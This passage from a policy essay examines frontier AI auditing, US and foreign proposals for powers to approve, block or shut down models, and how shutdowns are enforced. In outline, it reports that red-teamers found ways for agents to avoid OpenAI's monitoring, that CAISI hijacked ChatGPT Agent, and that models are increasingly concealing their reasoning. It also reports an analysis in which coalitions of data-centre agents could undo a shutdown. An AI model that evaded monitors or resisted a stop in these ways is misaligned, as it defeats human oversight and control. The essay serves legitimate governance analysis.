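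| 31 January 2027 | Adopted minimum standards for those controls and, if possible, had independent board members check that it is keeping to the accord |

No law enforces these dates. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes the news site Semafor calling the accord "nonbinding", so a company that hired nobody by New Year would break its promise to the president without breaking the law. That could still be expensive for a company that sells to the government. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the White House was considering giving the accord legal force when the companies signed it.

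The companies have publicly welcomed the idea. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said at the White House that they had agreed to several layers of auditing and controls, and stressed that the public must be confident the technology works as intended.

The bigger weakness is that the commitment specifies so little. Stan points out that it sets no deadline for the auditors to finish. An auditor hired on 31 December would have a month before the board committees are due to meet, which is long enough for a quick audit at the first level but far too short for one at the second. The White House said the companies will hire an auditor "to monitor model safety", as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. A company could meet that requirement whether its auditor has access to everything or just reads a monthly summary.

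It is also unclear how much of this concerns misuse. The technical controls are supposed to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", which describes a model acting unprompted. An auditor who checked only for that would not test whether a fraudster could get past the filters.

### Audits that have taken place

#### METR and Anthropic

METR has done more of this auditing than most organizations. In 2025 it reviewed a report by Anthropic on the risk of Anthropic's own models sabotaging the company's work. Brundage and colleagues count that review among the first audits at the lowest of the levels they define.

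METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November, examined how much AI was speeding up AI research, using internal data that Anthropic let METR access. METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. In a separate review, METR concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

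An outsider with access to the company's data said that the company's published description of its own situation was wrong in a direction that favoured the company. An audit should make this kind of challenge possible. The challenge concerned research speed rather than misuse, but research speed also affects misuse. If models improve twice as fast, defenders have less time to repair their software before criminals get tools of the same quality.

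Readers can't check METR's reasoning, however, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said that publishing it could accelerate other developers. That is plausible, since details of how AI speeds up research would help any competitor, but the reason is also convenient for Anthropic. Nobody outside the two organisations can tell how far each redaction was necessary.

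Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full version to the company's board and, in some cases, to a regulator. This seems the best approach, provided the regulator can keep it secure. In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) suggests that states could exchange confidential safety reports through a platform that financial regulators already use.

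#### METR and OpenAI

In October METR reported on the system that OpenAI used to monitor its internal AI agents. Two researchers, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, a safety research group, had deep access to the system and spent three weeks attacking it. They found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring, and learned that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs at all when the testing began. An outsider who saw only OpenAI's products could not have discovered that gap.

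#### Government institutes

Britain's AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test models before and after release, by agreement with the companies. Most of this testing is evaluation in the sense used above, but some of it comes close to an audit of safeguards.

In September 2025 OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a web browser and other software for its user. OpenAI's engineers at first thought the flaws were harmless because of other protections. CAISI combined the flaws with a method of hijacking the agent, and the attack succeeded about half the time. An attacker could have taken over the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

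AISI attacked OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse to test them. OpenAI gave it versions of the models without the usual refusals and let it read the reasoning of the system that monitors for dangerous requests. AISI submitted more than a dozen reports of weaknesses. This kind of access makes testers much more productive because they can see why an attack failed and adjust it.

The public accounts of such tests come from the two companies, which choose what to publish, so AISI's progress towards a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 is known only in outline.

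### Whether compulsory audits would work

The case for requiring audits rests on four assumptions: auditors can see what matters, they are competent, they are independent, and somebody acts on their findings. If any one of these fails badly, the audit may do harm by falsely reassuring people.

#### What auditors can see

An auditor below the third level works from samples and from what the company discloses. Suppose a developer runs 20 versions of its models, for different customers and its own staff, and one lacks a filter. An auditor who picks five at random has a 75% chance of missing it. If the company picks the five, the chance could be higher.

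Auditors can easily sample more versions of a system they know about, but this won't reveal a system they have never heard of. To find one, they need a full account of how the company uses its chips, which is technically hard to get. At the lower audit levels, they therefore have to accept the company's word that it has disclosed all its systems.

Auditors at every level rely partly on reading models' reasoning, which is getting harder to do. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) found that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and that they are getting better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to.

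An audit describes a system at one point in time, so a yearly audit like Illinois's could be out of date within weeks. Brundage and colleagues propose that an audit's conclusions lapse automatically when the company changes something important. That would work well for a new model, which is easy to notice, but less well for a small change to a filter, unless software reports the change.

For these reasons, claims about what an audit proves should be modest, but audits are still worth doing, given what two people found at OpenAI in three weeks.

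#### Competence

A full audit needs people who understand AI evaluation, computer security and corporate governance, and specialists in fields such as biology for particular tests. Hardly any organisation has all of them. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a lead auditor should take responsibility for the whole audit and hire specialists where needed, which would let a large accounting firm work with a small group of AI researchers.

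Auditors of frontier AI have no detailed standards for what to check, comparable to those accountants have for what counts as revenue, though a group of evaluators has published a first standard, AEF-1, on matters such as access and independence. Illinois will test auditors' competence before anyone has agreed on what they need to know. It will help if auditors use the year before the first audits to try out their methods.

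#### Independence

In most proposals, the developer chooses and pays the auditor, as companies do in financial auditing. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard, two companies that collapsed in accounting scandals, as warnings about auditors that depend on a few large clients. An AI auditor has a further reason to be lenient, because a developer that dislikes a report can refuse access next time.

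The usual rules on how much an auditor can depend on one client are hard to apply to such a small industry. In other fields, regulators become concerned when one client provides more than 10% or 15% of an audit firm's fees. A firm whose only work was auditing all six signatories of the White House accord, for equal fees, would get 16.7% from each, which is above both thresholds. It would need other kinds of work, or regulators would need to accept a higher threshold.

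People also move between the two sides. One person who wrote or advised on the Carnegie report has since joined Anthropic, and another has joined OpenAI. Nothing suggests that this affected the report, but many people qualified to audit a frontier developer have worked for one, hope to, or own shares in one. Brundage and colleagues propose barring lead auditors from holding shares in the company they audit, requiring other team members to disclose theirs, and imposing a waiting period on anyone who changes sides.

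A better remedy would be for someone other than the audited company to pay the auditor. Developers could contribute to a common fund, and a public body could assign the auditors. Brundage and colleagues wanted progress on alternatives by the end of 2026. The White House deadline is also the end of 2026, but under it each company hires its own auditor.

#### Action on the findings

The record so far is encouraging. OpenAI fixed the flaws CAISI found, and by late October it was monitoring every reinforcement learning run of its most capable models. On 10 November, five days after METR's assessment, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated research, although it based this on what it expected from future models, not what it had observed.

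But these companies had invited the auditors, and most of the repairs were cheap. Nobody has yet seen what happens when an auditor tells an unwilling company to delay a profitable model. Under the accord, the company could ignore the report. Under the Illinois law, it would face a published report and a fine of up to $1 million, about the price of one second-level audit. For a company with billions in revenue, the published report is probably the larger threat, since customers, insurers and courts can use it.

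An auditor also has no power to halt anything. An audit can prevent a dangerous release only if it takes place before the release and the auditor reports the result to someone who has the authority to block it.

### Reliance on a few small organisations

METR assessed Anthropic, helped to test OpenAI's monitoring and advised Congress within about two months. Relying so heavily on one small group is easy to criticize. If the group has a blind spot, every developer it examines may have the same one. If it loses its funding or its best staff, much of the outside scrutiny is lost too. And a group that depends on the goodwill of a few companies may soften its criticism without meaning to.

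METR's criticism of Anthropic's risk report is some evidence against the last charge. It doesn't answer the others, which concern capacity more than character.

Demand for audits could increase the supply of auditors. Six companies are supposed to hire auditors this month, and Illinois will require audits every year from 2028. CIO Dive reports that California is building a framework to help businesses find outside assessors, and quotes an expert who expects it to be a first step towards more required audits. Security testing firms and accountants could enter the field quickly, but they might turn audits into checklists. Brundage and colleagues want an accreditation scheme and a body that audits the auditors, like the one the United States created for accountants after Enron, but neither would be ready by the end of December.

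Another objection to private auditing is that governments should do the work themselves. Public testers don't depend on developers' fees, and they can see classified information about weapons that private auditors can't. Brundage and colleagues reply that most governments struggle to hire and keep enough experts, and that giving one institution all the power over AI oversight would be unwise. They prefer private auditors under public supervision. This approach seems right for auditing the security of model weights and compliance with company policy, where private firms already do similar work. Government institutes are hard to replace for tests of whether a model helps with biological or nuclear weapons, because few private firms could lawfully hold the information needed to judge the model's answers.

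## Powers to approve, block or shut down a model

The power to stop a dangerous model would normally belong to a government, which could intervene at four points. It could require its approval before a developer trains a model, or before the developer releases it. It could order a developer to withdraw a model that people are already using, or order the owner of a cluster to stop the chips. Officials need different information for each:

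| Power | What officials need to know | Misuse it could prevent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before training | Planned compute, training data, security of the weights | All use of the model, even by a thief | There is no model to test yet |
| Approval before release | Test results for the finished model, with and without safeguards | Misuse by customers, or by anyone who would download the weights | Testers may be too few or too slow |
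| Order to block a released model | How people can misuse it, who hosts it, whether similar models stay available | Further misuse through hosted accounts | Downloaded weights stay in use |
| Order to stop a cluster | Where it is, who controls it, what it is running and for whom | A forbidden training run or a large illegal service | Small servers escape notice |

Approval before training requires the most guesswork, but officials could still set useful conditions, such as leaving data about dangerous viruses out of the training set or protecting the weights against theft.

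The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that requiring approval before release is only as strong a safeguard as the capacity of CAISI, the US government's testing body, allows. If five developers each released a model every two months and each review took 30 days, CAISI would be reviewing two or three models at any time. That seems manageable for a well-funded agency, but a small one would have to either approve models it had barely tested or delay all of them.

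### What the US government does now

In early December 2026, Hashim, Irwin and Ford wrote in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. That approach has combined a voluntary review, export law and an informal request.

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order setting up a review of the most advanced models that was voluntary for developers. The government could examine a model's national security risks for up to a month before release, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026).

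Ten days later the Commerce Department issued the directive that led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's guide, calls this the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model. The directive applied only to foreign nationals, because US export law can treat giving a foreigner access to controlled technology as an export, even within the United States.

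According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards, essentially by asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic said the demonstration had found a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic had a large stake in the outcome, but the government never published its own account. The department later lifted the controls without explaining them (Zafar, *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access*, 2026), so outsiders can't tell whether the order prevented any attack.

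In late June, before OpenAI released GPT-5.6, the administration asked the company to stagger the launch because of security concerns (Stan, 2026, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*). NBC Palm Springs' *White House Requests OpenAI Restrict Release of New GPT 5.6 Model* (2026) describes a memo in which Sam Altman told staff that the government was approving access customer by customer. OpenAI complied but said such restrictions should not become the norm because they kept the model from people who defend computer systems. The company could in theory have refused, but the government had just taken a competitor's best models off the market.

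These two interventions are the best documented so far, and both date from June. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic has released Fable 5.2. No statute required federal permission for either release. A developer may well think it unwise to release a model over the White House's objections, but it has no published standard to meet, no fixed deadline for an answer and no clear way to appeal.

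### The proposals before Congress

Several bills would replace this improvised system with a legal one. They differ mainly in who must act before a dangerous model can be stopped:

| Proposal | Power | Who tests or decides | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised version | The government could block dangerous models | Independent organisations test them | Rep. Lori Trahan released it in November |
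| MONITOR Act | No advanced model could go on release without approval | Independent organisations test it | Sen. Adam Schiff announced it on 3 December |
| SAFE AI Act | The Commerce Secretary could block a release or issue an emergency halt | Government evaluators work inside the companies | Discussion draft |
| AI Kill Switch Act | The Homeland Security Secretary could order a slowdown or shutdown | The Secretary, after consulting Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence | Introduced in the House in July |
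| Sen. John Kennedy's bill | Developers would have to build in a shutdown mechanism | The developer builds it | Kennedy planned to introduce it on 16 September |
| Anthropic's draft | Commerce could ask a federal court to block a model | A judge decides | Leaked in October |

FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE would each set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department, and none would override stronger state laws. Of the three, Hashim and colleagues describe only MONITOR as a full licensing system, in which a developer must wait for approval. Under a blocking power such as FRONTIER's, a developer may go ahead until the regulator blocks it. An understaffed regulator would therefore delay harmless models under MONITOR and miss dangerous ones under FRONTIER.

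The FRONTIER bill has changed a lot since July. Americans for Responsible Innovation complained that the first version let developers decide whether to release a seriously dangerous model and would override state laws years before its system of private assessors was ready. In November Trahan made the bill's requirements a minimum that states may exceed and added a category of catastrophic risk from AI systems that improve themselves (Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Policy can still work on short timelines*). The bill still sets no binding federal safety standards, so officials might find it hard to explain why they had blocked one model and allowed another.

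A bill's definition of danger determines which misuse it covers. Under the July text of *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026), a risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure over 50 people, or cost owners over $1 billion in damaged or lost property. Help with a biological weapon could easily qualify, but help to thousands of unconnected fraudsters probably would not, even if their victims lost more than $1 billion in total.

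Of the proposals, SAFE would apply earliest in a model's development and comes closest to requiring approval before training. Evaluators would test models before a company used them internally, which matters because an employee can misuse a model before any customer has access to it. CAISI could also limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow or what goes into building its models. Most of SAFE's measures would start only after 18 months, so if Congress passed it in March 2027, they would apply from September 2028. The emergency halting power would begin almost at once.

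Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, the sponsors of the AI Kill Switch Act, say that the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law" in June. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) describes a graduated response that would let officials slow a model down before shutting it off. Developers would also have to report incidents and preserve evidence. Kennedy's plan deals with the shutdown mechanism itself, according to Stanciuc's summary in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (2026). A shutdown mechanism is of little use against misuse unless someone has the authority and information to use it.

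Other proposals overlap with these. Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would have let the federal government block unsafe models, imposed a duty of care on AI companies and overridden state AI laws (Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Senator Bernie Sanders would ban superintelligence, while Senator Josh Hawley's bill covers national security, civil liberties and labour. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would have CAISI track how much AI research AI systems are doing themselves, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. Approval before training depends on this kind of information.

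#### Anthropic's draft

Models would be hardest to block under the draft that Anthropic circulated in Congress, which Politico published on 16 October. The Commerce Department would have to show a federal court that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, explains that the judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to outside evaluators. The judge would also have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft doesn't tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

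If Anthropic's account of the evidence is right, the government would almost certainly have lost the Fable case under this standard. It might also lose a case it ought to win. For example, testers might find that a model can guide a novice through most of the steps to making a dangerous virus, though nobody is known to have tried to make one with it. The risk would be catastrophic, but a judge might not call it imminent until someone had started.

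Hashim says the draft has good provisions on company security and on models that escape containment. But it would let evaluators certify themselves and would never let the department set standards for them. It would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Anthropic has said that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that it will revise it.

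#### Prospects

In September, members of both parties told the Associated Press that no AI legislation would advance. Since then Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, has said he supports a kill switch for models that "go rogue" (Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*). Any bill that Congress hasn't passed by 3 January 2027 lapses with the current Congress, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The sponsors of the three main proposals are mostly Democrats, whose party takes control in January, but the president could still veto any bill that passes.

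### Powers in other countries

The European Union already has the legal power to block a model. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the European Commission may ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and it can fine a developer that refuses. The Act does not require the Commission's approval before release.

China comes closer to requiring a licence. Under rules in force since August 2023, companies that offer the public a generative AI service able to influence opinion must complete a security assessment and register with the authorities. In practice, they wait to be registered before launching. The rules also require generated content to uphold "core socialist values", so the procedure that could keep a dangerous model off the market also enforces political censorship.

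A single country can block a model. In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI made ChatGPT unavailable in Italy for about four weeks. The authority based its order on privacy law, much as the US Commerce Department later relied on export law.

### From an order to a stop

A government can issue a shutdown order in minutes, but the order prevents misuse only if the model stops running and stays stopped. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (Sahoo and Shenk, 2026) therefore defines shutdown by its result. It says officials should specify in advance what must happen, to which systems, by what deadline and for how long. They should also specify which failures the order must withstand and what independent evidence will show that it worked. For example, officials might require a company to stop every copy of a model within six hours and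 keep it off for 30 days, even if one cloud provider's login system is down, with network and power readings as proof.

An official may see that a company has accepted a shutdown order while some copies of the model are still running. Someone therefore has to measure what the servers are doing to confirm that every copy has stopped.

Companies increasingly use AI agents to run data centres, which could make a stop harder to enforce. Sahoo and Shenk analysed a hypothetical system in which five agents handle planning, scheduling, security, identity checks and continuity of service. From normal starting conditions, no single agent could undo a valid stop, but 10 of the 31 possible groups of agents could, with each agent using only its own permissions. A regulator who approved the agents one by one would therefore miss the problem.

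Sahoo and Shenk did this analysis by hand on one design, without running any software, so it can't show how often such a failure would happen. The remedies still seem sensible. A stop should stay in force when part of the system fails and cover any later copy of the same workload, and staff should have to prove where a program came from before restarting it. These rules would delay some legitimate restarts. People also need a way to enforce the stop that doesn't depend on the systems the agents control, such as a separate login and staff who can disconnect the servers by hand.

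#### A model in many data centres

Suppose an American company serves a closed model from 20 data centres, some of them abroad and some belonging to cloud providers. To stop it, the company would have to:

1. refuse new requests at every entrance, including those that cloud providers operate
2. end the tasks already running, since an agent may be hours into one
3. prevent automatic systems from replacing the copies that have stopped, as they normally do after a fault
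4. lock the weights on every server and in every backup
5. move hospitals, utilities and other essential users to a different model
6. have someone outside the serving team confirm that nothing is running

If a shutdown reached 99.9% of 10,000 servers, ten would keep running. At the rate assumed earlier for a server running Kimi K2, those ten could produce 50 billion tokens a month. If the company had blocked all outside access, most criminals couldn't use them, but an insider might be able to.

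Anthropic's June shutdown suggests that a willing company can act quickly. The directive arrived at 5:21 p.m., and by about 10:30 p.m. the Associated Press was reporting that both models were offline. Anthropic kept its other models running, including Claude Opus 4.8, so customers had something to switch to. Greenberg Traurig advised customers to check whether any internal tool or outside provider could still send requests to the suspended models. The firm also warned that a replacement might need its own tests, so operators of essential services should choose and test one before an emergency.

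Shutting down a model doesn't undo what it has already done. If an attacker has used the model to write malicious software and install it on a hospital's computers, that software keeps working after the model stops.

If the company refuses to obey, officials may have to go to the cluster's owner. Stopping every chip could interrupt unrelated customers, so an order should name particular jobs where possible. Pausing a training run is less disruptive because developers save copies of the weights as they go, but 100,000 idle H100s would cost $4.8 million a day at $2 per chip-hour. Al Ramiah and colleagues argue that rules get ignored if nobody enforces them, and that enforcement without verification encourages secret violations. Both points also apply to a single data centre.

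#### A model with open weights

These powers don't work on copies of an open-weight model on private computers. A government could order the developer to take down the weights, websites to stop distributing them and cloud companies to stop hosting the model, but this would only make the model less convenient to obtain and use.

An order against an AI company may achieve little. In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, and the company's app disappeared from Italian app stores, but its model weights remained available to download.

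Approval before release is the only one of the four powers that could reliably keep a finished open-weight model from criminals, and only if the developer is under the government's jurisdiction. The US government could not have made Moonshot, a Chinese company, wait before publishing Kimi K3.1 Pro. A developer could not meet a duty to be able to shut a model down once people had downloaded the weights, so if Congress applied that duty to open-weight models, it would in effect ban their publication.

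### Voluntary halts

A company can delay a model without being ordered to. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Smaller-scale research continues, though as an experiment the company will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

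Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that Anthropic's six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Such a small effect is plausible because Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their methods during the delay and other companies have not stopped training.

Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. This is the more useful step against criminals, because customers can't misuse models they don't have access to. But its existing models remain available, and the pause protects people only while the new models' weights are secure and no competitor releases an equally capable model.

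Anthropic can end either halt at any time, and it decides for itself whether its filters are good enough. Many people in the industry seem to want firmer constraints. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement in July asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing automated AI research. In September, according to Stanciuc, Amodei called on the industry to slow down and Altman agreed the same day. Each company has a reason to wait for the others to slow down first. A government that could order all of them to pause would remove that reason, at least within its own borders.

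### The danger of abuse

The same power would let a government punish a company it dislikes. The Trump administration had already designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over military uses of Claude, so it was reasonable to ask whether security was the real reason for the June order. Even if it was, an official who can withdraw a company's main product without giving reasons can also ask that company for favours. Approving customers one at a time could also tempt officials to give their friends a better model than their critics get.

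If the government has no power to approve, block or shut down models, the public has to rely on developers to withdraw dangerous ones, even when that would cost them billions. Anthropic accepts that this is not enough, and said in its June statement that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

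A short-lived emergency order would address much of both concerns. US federal courts can issue temporary restraining orders before hearing the other side, but these normally expire within 14 days unless the court extends them. Congress could similarly let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model immediately, on written grounds, and require a judge to confirm the order within 14 days. The judge should weigh the harm of leaving the model available against the harm of blocking it, and consider whether criminals could get the same help from another model. The June controls lasted 18 days, so under this rule the government would have had to defend them in court or drop them.

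The standard of proof should also depend on whether a mistake can be reversed. Customers lose a few weeks of access if officials wrongly suspend a hosted model, but no later order can recall the weights of a model that helps people make pathogens if officials wrongly let a developer publish them. It therefore makes sense to require approval before developers publish the weights of the most capable models, and to let them release hosted models without a licence as long as a regulator can suspend those models quickly.
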